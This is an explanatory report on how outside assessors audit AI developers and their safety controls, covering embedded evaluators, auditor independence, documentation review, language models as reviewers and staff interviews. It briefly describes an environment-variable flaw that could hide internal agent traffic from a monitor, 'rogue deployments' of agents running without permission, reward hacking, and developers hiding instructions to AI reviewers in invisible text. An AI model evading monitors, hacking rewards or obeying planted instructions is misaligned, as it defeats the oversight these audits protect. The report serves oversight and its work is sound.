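Norvale's auditors only visit, but embedded evaluators need broader access because they investigate systems that outsiders may not know exist. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving them the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as intended. A developer that refused a request would have to explain why.

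METR's work at Anthropic shows why access to infrastructure matters. Changing a single environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it runs) could disguise traffic from internal AI agents, making the monitoring system much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A reviewer who had only the monitoring policy would probably have missed it.

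#### Fixed, flexible or continuous

A fixed-duration assessment ends on an agreed date, which makes it easy to budget for, but nobody knows at the start how long the work will take. The investigation at OpenAI was planned for two days but took six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits so that the evaluators could resolve questions and fill gaps in earlier versions of their report. If OpenAI had insisted on the original date, the report would have been weaker.

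A flexible assessment lasts until the evaluators have met agreed criteria, such as completing a set of tests or answering each question to a specified level of confidence. This gives them time to follow up on unexpected findings, but they and the developer may disagree about when there is enough evidence. A maximum duration can limit the developer's commitment.

In a continuous assessment, the evaluators stay with the developer. Charnock and colleagues prefer this because developers change their models, tools and permissions so often that a finished assessment soon goes out of date. Regulators in other industries already work this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the regulator of national banks keeps staff on site at those with more than $500 billion in assets. Dario Amodei has committed Anthropic to a similar arrangement,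 in which an outside team gets desks, company laptops and ongoing access.

#### Announced or unannounced

Certification bodies normally agree audit dates with the client in advance. They may also audit at short notice or unannounced to investigate complaints, respond to changes or follow up on a suspended certificate, provided they have already told clients the conditions for such audits. TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its visits to PIP, which shows the risk of relying on scheduled visits.

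Evaluators can assess a frontier developer by one-off agreement, on a regular schedule, after a trigger such as a serious incident or a new model, or unannounced. Both embedded assessments so far were arranged by one-off agreement. Charnock and colleagues warn that this lets developers invite evaluators when they expect good results. A regular schedule removes that choice but gives the developer time to tidy its documents and prepare its staff.

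Unannounced visits avoid both problems but are hard to arrange at an AI company, where an evaluator may need vetting, a company laptop and an escort before seeing anything useful. The two sides would have to agree on access months ahead and leave only the date open. Continuous assessment largely removes this difficulty, since evaluators already in the building can ask to see a system without warning.

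#### Costs and objections

Apart from leaks of intellectual property, developers worry most about legal exposure. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its own security consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI developer might fear a similar order for an evaluator's notes. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, this risk falls only on the companies that agree to them. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance how to handle such orders, but accept that developers must bear much of the risk, because an assessment that could never embarrass the developer would be worth little. That seems right, and it is also an argument for making the assessments compulsory.

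An assessment can also disrupt the company. If evaluators attack a live monitoring system, they may set off false alarms or interrupt real work, so the company has to label or otherwise contain their traffic. Staff may speak less freely, or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators can't see.

The biggest constraint may be how few organisations can do this work. Evaluators who spend months inside one company are unavailable to test other companies' models before release. At OpenAI, the evaluators had so much material that they had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. The two assessments support this for short, narrow investigations, but nobody has yet tried the continuous version the paper recommends.

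### Does it matter who pays the assessor?

The rules for certification bodies bar them from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out those clients' internal audits under another name. If a certification body has done internal audits for a company, the recognised safeguard is to wait at least two years before certifying that company. The same interval applies to individual auditors who have worked for the client as consultants.

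These rules prevent assessors from judging their own advice, but they don't remove another conflict of interest. The client chooses and pays the certification body, and can switch to a different one. Certification bodies must show that financial pressure does not compromise their impartiality, which is much easier to claim than to prove. Good evidence on how much this conflict matters comes from outside AI.

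#### The Gujarat trial

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain industrial plants to submit pollution audits by private auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system that allocated auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements to check them, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

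Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most.

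Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the new system caused the improvement. It is weaker evidence about any single part of the system, because the researchers changed the choice of auditor, the source of payment and the checking together. A reformer who copied only the central fund could not count on the same result. A dishonest or careless AI auditor would also be harder to catch, because a second technician can measure a chimney again, but no instrument can measure whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its safety framework. Some AI evidence can be rechecked, though. For example, a second assessor could run Norvale's test suite on the same version and compare the results.

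#### Factory audits

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits that big brands use to check working conditions in their suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when one of them had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

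These auditors were not assigned at random, and the study counts only the violations they reported, with no independent measure of the true number. A factory that pays for its own audit may be better run, and a factory may have fixed its problems by the time an auditor returns. Still, the payment result agrees with the Gujarat trial, and the training result supports ISO/IEC 42006's attention to competence.

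The finding on repeat visits raises a problem for continuous embedded assessments. Embedded evaluators get to know the company, but after sharing an office with a safety team for a year, they may come to see its problems the way the team does. Charnock and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest that the evaluators' non-embedded coworkers review the findings periodically. Rotating the embedded evaluators would be a stronger safeguard, but some of the knowledge they have built up would be lost.

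The Illinois law's ban on financial ties and result-dependent fees solves only part of the payment problem. The developer still hires the auditor every year, so it can legally drop a strict one the next year. Plants in Gujarat had much the same power over their auditors before the trial.

### The White House Accord

The largest current test of these ideas in AI is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) counts four layers, adding internal monitoring to those three, and mentions that federal legislation could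 follow.

The Accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement. Each company has until 31 December 2026 to set up an internal team and engage an outside auditor to "monitor model safety". By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for its controls, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord.

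The Accord specifies that auditors will assess whether the companies' internal controls work, but it leaves out most of what a certification body would have to settle first. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might also assess controls that it helped to design, which ISO/IEC 42006 would forbid. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the Accord sets no date for the auditors to finish.

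Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary associated with Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules, partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms would probably gain from rules that favoured established auditors over research groups such as METR, which is a reason to be cautious about their remedies, especially making accreditation a condition. Their complaint about the missing rules does not depend on their motives, and the Gujarat trial supports it with evidence from people who were not selling audits.

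Under current plans, each company will hire its own auditor, the same arrangement that produced the false pollution readings. Assigning auditors at random may be impractical with six companies and few qualified evaluators, but the companies could pay into a common fund that hires the auditors, and a second team could repeat a sample of the tests. Both steps would need the companies' consent but not new legislation.

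The order of the deadlines is also a problem, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for their controls are due. An auditor who signs a contract on 31 December may have to agree a scope and a fee before knowing all the criteria, and would have at most a month to produce anything for the board committees to read.

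## Reviewing the documentation

Norvale's auditors do most of their reading in stage 1, looking for gaps in the company's plan for controlling the assistant before spending much time with the engineers.

### What to ask for, and in what order

The auditors start with the scope of the management system, which ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) requires the organisation to document. Knowing the scope helps them notice when a procedure leaves out a team or product it should cover. They read the AI policy next because it states top management's intentions and commitments. They then review the risk assessment, including the criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and the impact assessment, which covers effects on individuals, groups and society.

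The statement of applicability connects these risks to controls. Annex A of the standard lists reference controls, and an organisation may add its own. The organisation must justify both the controls it includes and those it leaves out. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* says that it must also compare its chosen controls with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any necessary ones. SAP lists its statement, *ISO 42001 Statement of Applicability*, on its website, although many companies show theirs only to auditors and customers.

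Auditors can take a risk from the risk assessment and look in the statement for the control that addresses it, or take an excluded control and ask which risk it would have addressed. Suppose Norvale has excluded a control on suppliers because it builds the assistant itself. If the documents show that the assistant runs on another company's servers, Norvale still relies on a supplier, and that reason doesn't justify the exclusion.

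Auditors read procedures, test reports and incident records last, because they need to know what the controls are for before judging them. ISO/IEC accepts documented information in any format, so a wiki page or a ticket in the release tool can be as good as a signed PDF. Incident records are worth comparing with the risk assessment, because an incident of a kind the assessment doesn't cover suggests that someone should have revised it.

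### The technical documentation for high-risk systems

A provider of a high-risk system in the EU needs a further file. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, it must draw up the technical documentation before it puts the system on the market or into service, and then keep the file up to date. The file has to be clear and full enough for authorities and notified bodies to assess whether the system complies. The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets the minimum contents in nine items:

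| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | General description: intended purpose, version, hardware, user interface, instructions for use |
| 2 | Development: design choices, architecture, training data, human oversight, testing, cybersecurity |
| 3 | Monitoring and control: capabilities, limitations, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable risks |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit this system |
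| 5 | The risk management system |
| 6 | Relevant changes over the system's life |
| 7 | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead |
| 8 | The EU declaration of conformity |
| 9 | The plan for monitoring the system after release |

An assessor may find changes that nobody tested by comparing the test reports in item 2 of Annex IV, which are dated and signed by the people responsible, with the changes described in item 6. However, item 6 covers only "relevant" changes and Annex IV doesn't define the word, so a provider could leave out a change that it wrongly thought harmless.

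The assessor also needs to check the intended purpose in item 1 against material outside the file. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) points out that the Act defines this purpose by reference to the instructions for use and the promotional material as well as the technical documentation. If the file describes a tool that sorts CVs for a recruiter to read, but the sales brochure offers automatic rejection, the assessor can't rely on the file alone.

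Many providers build on a model that another company trained. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) argues that these providers must document the layers they control, such as their fine-tuning data and the documents the system retrieves, but can largely rely on the supplier's documentation for the underlying model. An assessor who demands a record of everything in that model's training data is asking for more than the Act requires.

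Smaller companies may present the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. The Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of less than €150 million, according to *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) by ACT, a trade association that lobbied for the change.

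Norvale would not need an Annex IV file while its assistant only answers questions about deliveries. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) uses an online shop's chatbot as its example of a system with transparency duties only. If Norvale adapted the assistant to screen job applicants, it would need the whole file.

### From requirement to evidence

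Before auditors can compare a document with a standard, they have to break the standard into requirements that they can check one at a time. The clause of ISO/IEC 42001 on the AI policy takes up a third of a page and contains at least eight. The policy must suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for setting objectives, and include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. The organisation must also document the policy, refer in it to other policies where relevant, communicate it to staff and make it available to interested parties as appropriate. Auditors can check the first four requirements by reading the policy, but they have to ask staff whether they were told about it. One published breakdown of the whole standard has 159 questions.

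*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) does the same for the AI Act. It breaks the duty to keep the technical documentation up to date into separate questions about how often the provider reviews the documentation and whether it updates it whenever it changes the architecture or adds a third-party component. A provider asked only whether its documentation is up to date will usually say yes, whereas the narrower questions require a date or an example.

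The auditors then map each requirement to a document, preferably to a paragraph. A requirement with nothing beside it may be a gap, or the company may meet it without having written anything down, so the auditors should ask before drawing a conclusion. Where there is a document, they check five things. For Norvale's release procedure, the results might be:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Yes. Norvale supplied it on the first request |
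| Is it current? | Yes. Norvale reviewed it this year, and the tools and job titles in it are still in use |
| Has the right person approved it? | Yes. The approval covers this version |
| Does it cover the whole scope? | Unclear. It applies to every "update" but never defines the word |
| Does it agree with the other documents? | No. See below |

An auditor who stopped after the third check would have passed the procedure. The fourth check leaves open whether the procedure covers the assistant's standing instructions, which engineers call the system prompt. This is more serious because the risk assessment relies on the release procedure to control the risk of a careless change to those instructions. But the guide for the team that writes the instructions allows an editor to publish new wording on the same day and doesn't mention testing. An editor who shortened the instructions could delete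 the sentence that stops the assistant from giving medical advice, and customers would get the new version within hours.

The auditors can't tell from the documents whether this happens. Norvale's staff may all understand "update" to include the instructions, and the editors may run the tests even though no guide requires it. So the auditors would note the missing definition in their stage 1 report and plan how to find out.

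They do the same with other claims in the documents:

| Claim in Norvale's documents | How the auditors could verify it |
|---|---|
| Every update passes the test suite before release | Choose some releases and look for test results with earlier dates |
| The safety lead reviews the results before signing | Ask the safety lead to go through a recent sign-off, and watch the next one |
| At most 0.5% of answers in the tests are harmful | Run the suite again on the same version, then try new prompts |
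| The release procedure controls changes to the standing instructions | Ask an editor to describe the last change, and compare the history of the instructions with the test runs |

Verifying every sentence would take many times the 11.5 auditor days. The auditors should choose claims that would leave a serious risk uncontrolled if they were false. All four claims above qualify, but the auditors could probably accept without checking what Norvale says about how often it reviews the layout of its templates.

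### What reading can and cannot find

Auditors can find a missing process with little effort by reading the documentation. If no document covers what happens when a supplier changes the underlying model, for example, they can ask about it in their first conversation.

Reviewing the documentation can also expose a weak test. Suppose Norvale's procedure lets engineers rerun the suite after a failure without changing anything, and an update passes if it gives no more than five harmful answers in 1,000. An update that gives harmful answers 0.7% of the time would still pass a single run about 30% of the time. With three attempts, its chance of passing at least once rises to about two thirds, if the runs are independent. The auditors can work this out from the procedure before any testing.

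Contradictions are harder to spot than reviewers might expect. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites psychological research in which people struggled to notice contradictions in unfamiliar texts, particularly when the conflicting passages were far apart. Norvale's risk assessment and its guide for editors are separate documents, probably written by different people, and someone reading them on different days could easily miss the conflict. Following one term, such as "update" or "approval", through all the documents in a single sitting makes such conflicts easier to spot.

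Reading the documents is much less useful for finding out whether they are true. PIP's design file, for example, specified the correct gel. How well a file is written may depend more on the writer's skill than on whether engineers follow the process it describes. Auditors also cannot count on the documents to reveal a risk that nobody at the company thought of, although a technical expert may notice the omission.

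Even so, assessors have good reasons to begin with documents. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) cites AI compliance assessors who described technical documentation as "the most important factor" in their judgements. It also lists other materials assessors may use, including source code and transcripts of staff interviews.

### Trade secrets and legal exposure

Companies are often least willing to share the documents that would help an assessor most. A frank test report lists the product's weaknesses, and an architecture description could save a competitor months of work.

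The AI Act gives notified bodies access in steps. The rules are in Annex VII, reproduced in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amended text of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke. The notified body examines the technical documentation and, where relevant to its task, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. It may ask the provider for more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself, as appropriate. It can access the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity. It must also make a reasoned request and show that it needs the access. Laws protecting intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

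This order protects the provider, but the notified body may spend a lot of time on weaker evidence before it sees the most direct kind.

Redaction is simpler and works well if the hidden passage has no bearing on a requirement. Norvale can black out the price in its contract with a model supplier. But if it blacks out the clause on how much notice the supplier must give before changing the model, the auditors can't tell whether Norvale would have time to test the new version. They should treat that requirement as unverified and ask to read the original on Norvale's premises. Embedded evaluators have an advantage because they work on site, where they can read sensitive originals under the developer's own physical security. Charnock and colleagues include assessment results, agents' logs and incident reports among the documents such evaluators could see.

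Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A provider that has reason to consider its high-risk system non-compliant must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. An internal report describing a flaw could prove that the provider had such a reason. The provider must keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise engineers to write less down, or to send their findings through the legal department in the hope that privilege will protect those findings.

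If many companies take that advice, assessors will struggle to tell whether a short incident file means that few incidents happened or that few were written up. Comparing the file with the number of customer complaints would help. Marino and colleagues found almost no public AI Act documentation for real systems, and they suggest that confidentiality or legal privilege may be the reason.

### Language models as document reviewers

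Reviewing documentation carefully is expensive. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that assessing one system under the AI Act can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500. *Instant EU AI Act Compliance Tool*, a page by the vendor Aimperia, puts a legal audit at €10,000 to €50,000 or more, though Aimperia gains from making the alternative to its product look expensive. These costs explain much of the interest in using language models to read the documentation.

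Many of the cheap tools available don't read documents. Of the 12 compliance checkers that Tao and colleagues examined, eight were questionnaires, so their results depended on the user's answers. The checkers covered risk classification fairly consistently, but covered data governance, robustness and cybersecurity less consistently. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on them may give companies a false sense of compliance.

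#### AIReg-Bench

AIReg-Bench tests a task closer to an assessor's. Because real documentation was unavailable, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 120 excerpts of documentation for fictional high-risk systems. The excerpts cover eight uses, including hiring and credit scoring. Each concerns one of five articles of the AI Act, on risk management, data, logging, human oversight, or accuracy and security. The researchers told the model to aim for compliance in a third of the excerpts and to breach the article in a particular way in the rest.

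Six people with legal training, some of them still students, labelled the excerpts. Three of them read each excerpt and scored the probability that the system complied, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Ten language models then scored the same excerpts using the same legal text, and the researchers compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores.

The measure of agreement was weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 0.863, and was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. GPT-5 scored 0.849. o3 mini did worst, with 0.624, and was far too generous, scoring above the experts on 54.2% of excerpts and below them on only 1.7%. On average, five of the ten models were more generous than the experts and five were harsher. Asking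 GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical" made it less generous but worse on every other measure.

Being too lenient in a conformity assessment is more dangerous than being too strict, because a missed breach may affect the public, while a false alarm takes up some of an auditor's time.

The experts did not always agree with one another either. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect, and Marino and colleagues consider this too low for strong conclusions. One credit-scoring excerpt received scores of 1, 5 and 5. A model that gave it a 1 would count as badly wrong, even though one of the three experts also gave it a 1.

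All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. The task is a bigger limitation, because each excerpt concerns a single article and a language model was instructed to write the breaches. A real assessor may have to review hundreds of pages, with a definition missing from one document and a conflicting rule in another. High agreement on AIReg-Bench is good evidence that models can judge a short, self-contained description, but it provides little evidence about whether they would have caught Norvale's problem.

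The scoring instructions may matter as well. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) compared a model's scores for AI safety initiatives with human scores and found average differences of 1.0 to 2.0 points on a five-point scale. The best models on AIReg-Bench were off by less than half a point. *Automated Analysis* suggests that its model lacked worked examples or a detailed scoring guide.

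#### Missing passages and planted errors

Later studies of related skills have had less encouraging results, and the most worrying for an assessor of documents concern omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models checking clinical notes against transcripts of consultations were close to chance at noticing missing information. It suggests that this is because the question "is anything missing?" gives the model no text to check. A companion study, *One note in three* (2026), reports on two methods built to find omissions. One caught 24.6% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. The other caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

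Although the documents differ, a safety procedure that doesn't define "update" has the same kind of omission as the clinical notes. Breaking the standard into requirements should help, because an auditor can then ask a model to quote the passage that defines "update" instead of asking whether the procedure is complete. If the model can't quote one, the auditor knows to check the procedure for that definition.

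Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 research papers, many of them contradictions between parts of the same paper. Two models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the models had not received. Both models were old by 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models' abilities, but the gain from adding one instruction is more likely to hold for them.

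Reviews that use several models still need people. *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026) used several models to check automated software workflows against a list of rules. The models disagreed systematically, with some flagging certain kinds of rule too often, and a person still had to decide 424 cases (43%). When GPT-5 decided those cases instead, experts agreed with it on 87% of a sample of 79. That level of agreement is good enough for sorting cases into likely and unlikely problems, but a certification body could hardly defend a finding on that basis alone.

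Specialised assistants are not reliably better than general ones. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 questions about the AI Act to five purpose-built assistants and three off-the-shelf systems. Only two of the five consistently beat the off-the-shelf systems. The test covered knowledge of the law, which a reviewer needs, but included no company documents to review.

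Another risk, Marino and colleagues warn, is that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a favourable result from the model reviewing it. A developer might, for instance, repeat the wording of the Act in every paragraph or hide instructions to the model in text that a human reader would not see.

Norvale's auditors could still save a lot of time by using a model to search the company's documents, if the company permits them to upload these. The model could find every passage that mentions a change to the assistant and list, with page references, who may make the change and what testing it needs. The auditors would then read those passages themselves, with the risk assessment and the editors' guide open side by side.

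## Interviewing and observing staff

The auditors could not tell from the documents whether anyone runs the test suite before an editor changes the assistant's standing instructions (the system prompt), but Norvale's staff could tell them in a minute.

Charnock and colleagues point out that the staff who build and run safety systems know things that formal documents leave out, including where the gaps are. Staff can also explain exceptions. For example, the release log may show that an engineer skipped the tests one night in March, but auditors would have to ask staff to find out that the test server was down, or that the team has skipped the tests on busy nights ever since.

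The auditors can also find out whether the people named in a procedure know their part and can do it. Suppose Norvale's procedure names a deputy to sign off updates when the safety lead is on holiday. The deputy may never have seen a test report, or may not have permission to open one. *Quality in the Supply Chain*, a guide to good quality-management audits from UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, says auditors should check that all staff covered by the system understand how their own job affects the results.

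According to BSI's *Evaluate the effectiveness of the system part 2*, companies' internal auditors tend to rely on documents and records alone, without interviewing enough people or watching enough of the work.

### Choosing whom to interview

If Norvale's managers pick the interviewees, the auditors will probably meet the people who know the procedure best. The Auditor's *Conducting Successful Audit Interviews* advises auditors to choose a cross-section of jobs themselves rather than let the client steer them to the same experienced people every time.

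A single requirement may call for interviews with staff at several levels. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) gives the example of a rule that only certain people may hold administrator accounts. It suggests interviewing those who decide what access each role needs, those responsible for information security, and the system administrators. The administrators are the most likely to know about an account that somebody opened in a hurry and never closed. For Norvale's release rule, the auditors would want to interview the safety lead, the release engineers and the editors who write the standing instructions.

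*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes several levels of review for checking whether a developer keeps to its own framework. The "minimalist" level uses sources such as organisation charts, board minutes and interviews with senior executives. Reviewers interview ordinary staff only from the next level up. At Norvale, a minimalist review would interview only senior executives, who may sincerely believe that every update goes through the suite.

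The number of interviews matters too. Suppose six of Norvale's 24 engineers and testers know that some changes skip the tests. If the auditors interview three of the 24 at random, they have about a 60% chance of interviewing at least one who knows. If each of the six would mention it only half the time, the chance of hearing about it falls to about 34%. Interviewing six people would raise that chance to 57%. If both auditors spend an hour on each interview and half an hour writing it up, six interviews take 18 working hours, or more than two of their 11.5 days.

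Where possible, auditors should interview staff without their manager present, since few engineers will describe a shortcut in front of the person who approved it. If the manager insists on staying, the auditors should record that and give reassuring answers less weight.

### Asking about the last time

Auditors can ask an engineer, "What did you release most recently, and what did you do first?" This is harder to answer by reciting the procedure than "How do you release an update?", and the answer gives the auditors a date to look up. If the engineer says that urgent fixes are rare, the auditors can ask when the last one was.

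*Audit Interview*, a guide from the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending, recommends starting with general, open questions and leaving sensitive ones until the interviewee is more at ease. Under the guide's method, interviewers preferably work in pairs, so that one can ask the questions while the other takes notes and checks that they have covered every topic. At the end of each part, the interviewer summarises the answers and asks whether the summary is right. The pair also keeps a separate list of documents the interviewee promises to send.

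Sending the questions in advance helps people remember old events and find the relevant files. But according to the guide, someone who has seen the full list may use it to take control of a difficult interview. Norvale's auditors could tell the engineer they want to discuss recent releases, without saying which ones.

Interview notes should separate what the engineer did, what they heard from a colleague and what they think. Opinions can still be useful. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking a developer's technical staff whether its current methods for keeping models aligned will still be reliable in three, six and twelve months. No record could confirm such a forecast, but if most of the researchers expect a method to fail within six months and the company's plans assume it will last for years, the evaluators should find out why.

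The European Court of Auditors also advises interviewers to notice tone of voice, expressions and gestures, which it says convey as much as half of the communication in an interview. This advice is risky for an assessor, since an engineer may look nervous because of a hidden problem or because two strangers are taking notes. An assessor can ask another question if someone seems nervous, but should not include the nervousness in a finding.

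### Watching the work

Interviews work best at the interviewee's desk, where the interviewer can easily ask to be shown how something is done. Homewood and colleagues describe a fuller version, the walkthrough, in which the reviewer follows a process from start to finish and notes each step and who is responsible for it. Embedded evaluators, who have employee-like access, can also sit in on meetings. Charnock and colleagues expect this to show whether staff make decisions about deployment and incidents as the written process describes.

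A demonstration can settle some questions immediately. Norvale's auditors could ask an editor to prepare a change to the standing instructions and stop just before publishing it. If the "publish" button works without a test result, the tool doesn't enforce the rule. The auditors still wouldn't know how often anyone had published untested wording.

The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the evidence standard for audits of US public companies, notes two weaknesses of observation: it covers only the moment when the auditor is watching, and people may work differently because someone is there. A safety lead who usually signs off the week's updates without reading the test results will surely open them when an auditor is watching. The auditors could instead pick an update from last month and ask which answers failed and why the safety lead accepted them. Someone who had read the results might have forgotten some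 details, but would probably remember others.

### How much weight a statement carries

An engineer who wrongly says "we always run the tests" may be lying, but there are more ordinary explanations. The engineer may be describing the rule, only the releases he or she handled, or how things worked before the company changed its release tool.

Under AS 1105, a financial auditing rule, asking a company's staff "by itself, does not provide sufficient audit evidence" that a control is effective. Some auditors break this rule. *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the SEC, the US securities regulator, mentions "only performing inquiries" as one way auditors have failed to respond properly to the risk of fraud.

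Management-system auditing is more relaxed. ISO's definition of audit evidence includes verifiable statements of fact, so an engineer's statement can count as evidence alongside the release log. The statement only has to be checkable, so a hurried auditor might record it without checking it.

The looser definition makes some sense, because a management system standard also covers what people know. If staff are required to be aware of the AI policy, an engineer who can explain what it means for releases provides direct evidence of that awareness. But when the requirement is that every update passes the suite, the engineer's word is only second-hand evidence of something the computer should have recorded. Norvale's auditors should follow the stricter financial rule for anything that leaves a record.

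They could also borrow the PCAOB's rule on conflicting evidence. When two sources disagree, the auditor must do what is necessary to resolve the conflict and consider whether it affects other parts of the audit. If the safety lead turns out to be wrong about which changes go through the suite, the auditors should recheck everything else they accepted on the safety lead's word.

### Why staff hold back

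Homewood and colleagues give psychological and organisational reasons why employees might withhold information from a reviewer or alter it. Employees may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or believe that speaking up will change nothing. They may also want to protect their pay, or belong to a team with an unspoken agreement to keep quiet. The paper cites a study in which employees were dishonest as a group when they shared a reward, and suggests that a model release or a rising company valuation could act as a similar shared reward at a frontier developer.

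The remaining reasons are legal. Employees who have signed confidentiality agreements may not know what they are allowed to tell an outsider. The company's lawyers may already want engineers to write less down, and may also prefer them to give short answers.

Managers can also coach staff before the audit, a familiar problem in inspections of factory working conditions. Auditors might detect coaching when three engineers use the same phrase, or when someone recites the rule perfectly but can't describe a single release. Asking for recent cases and demonstrations helps because a year of releases is much harder to rehearse than a paragraph of procedure.

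However, Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell outside reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management. An engineer who has given up on complaining internally may welcome a reviewer's questions.

#### Protecting people who speak

Homewood and colleagues propose remedies including private interviews, anonymous surveys and reporting channels, and strong protection for whistleblowers. Management can also tell employees exactly what their confidentiality agreements cover and what they should share with the reviewer. Norvale could do this in one email before the auditors arrive.

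Anonymity is difficult in a small company. If only two people at Norvale release updates, a survey answer that describes the release tool in any detail will narrow the possible writers to those two. The auditors also can't ask an anonymous writer for a date or an example unless the channel allows replies. Whistleblower protection may deter a manager from sacking an employee, but it does less for a contractor whose contract Norvale can simply let expire.

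The paper also suggests bonuses for compliance and penalties for non-compliance, but these seem more likely to backfire. A team that loses its bonus when an auditor finds a problem has a shared reason to hide it, much like the groups in the study the paper cites. A reward for reporting problems would be safer.

Auditors can give the employees they interview some protection. They can ask everyone in a team the same questions, so that a later request for records doesn't point to one person. They can also treat what an employee tells them as a lead and base the finding on records, so the report doesn't have to mention the conversation. If the employee's statement is the only evidence, though, the auditors may have to choose between exposing the employee and leaving the problem out.

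If staff won't answer questions, or lawyers won't let them, the assessor should not assume that the organization meets the standard. In Ross and Pillitteri's scheme, a finding of "other than satisfied" can mean that the assessor could not get enough information to decide.

### METR's questions to four AI companies

In early 2026 METR tried out several of these methods at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Charnock and colleagues report that all four companies answered METR's detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities, their internal use of AI and how they monitored it.

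Because METR wrote the questions, a company has to answer them or visibly decline. When it publishes a report on its own model, it chooses the topics and can leave out any on which it has little to say.

The companies' answers included information missing from their public documentation. For example, METR found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track the computing power used internally. A company that tracks it poorly might not notice an agent using computing power without permission, and few companies would volunteer such a weakness in a public report.

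METR also interviewed staff. An Anthropic employee said that strengthening training environments was the "[m]ain way we've defended against reward hacks", where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The remark shows which defence the company was relying on, but not how well it worked. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has separately acknowledged that it hasn't measured the effectiveness of its process for reviewing training environments, and that some problematic environments got through.

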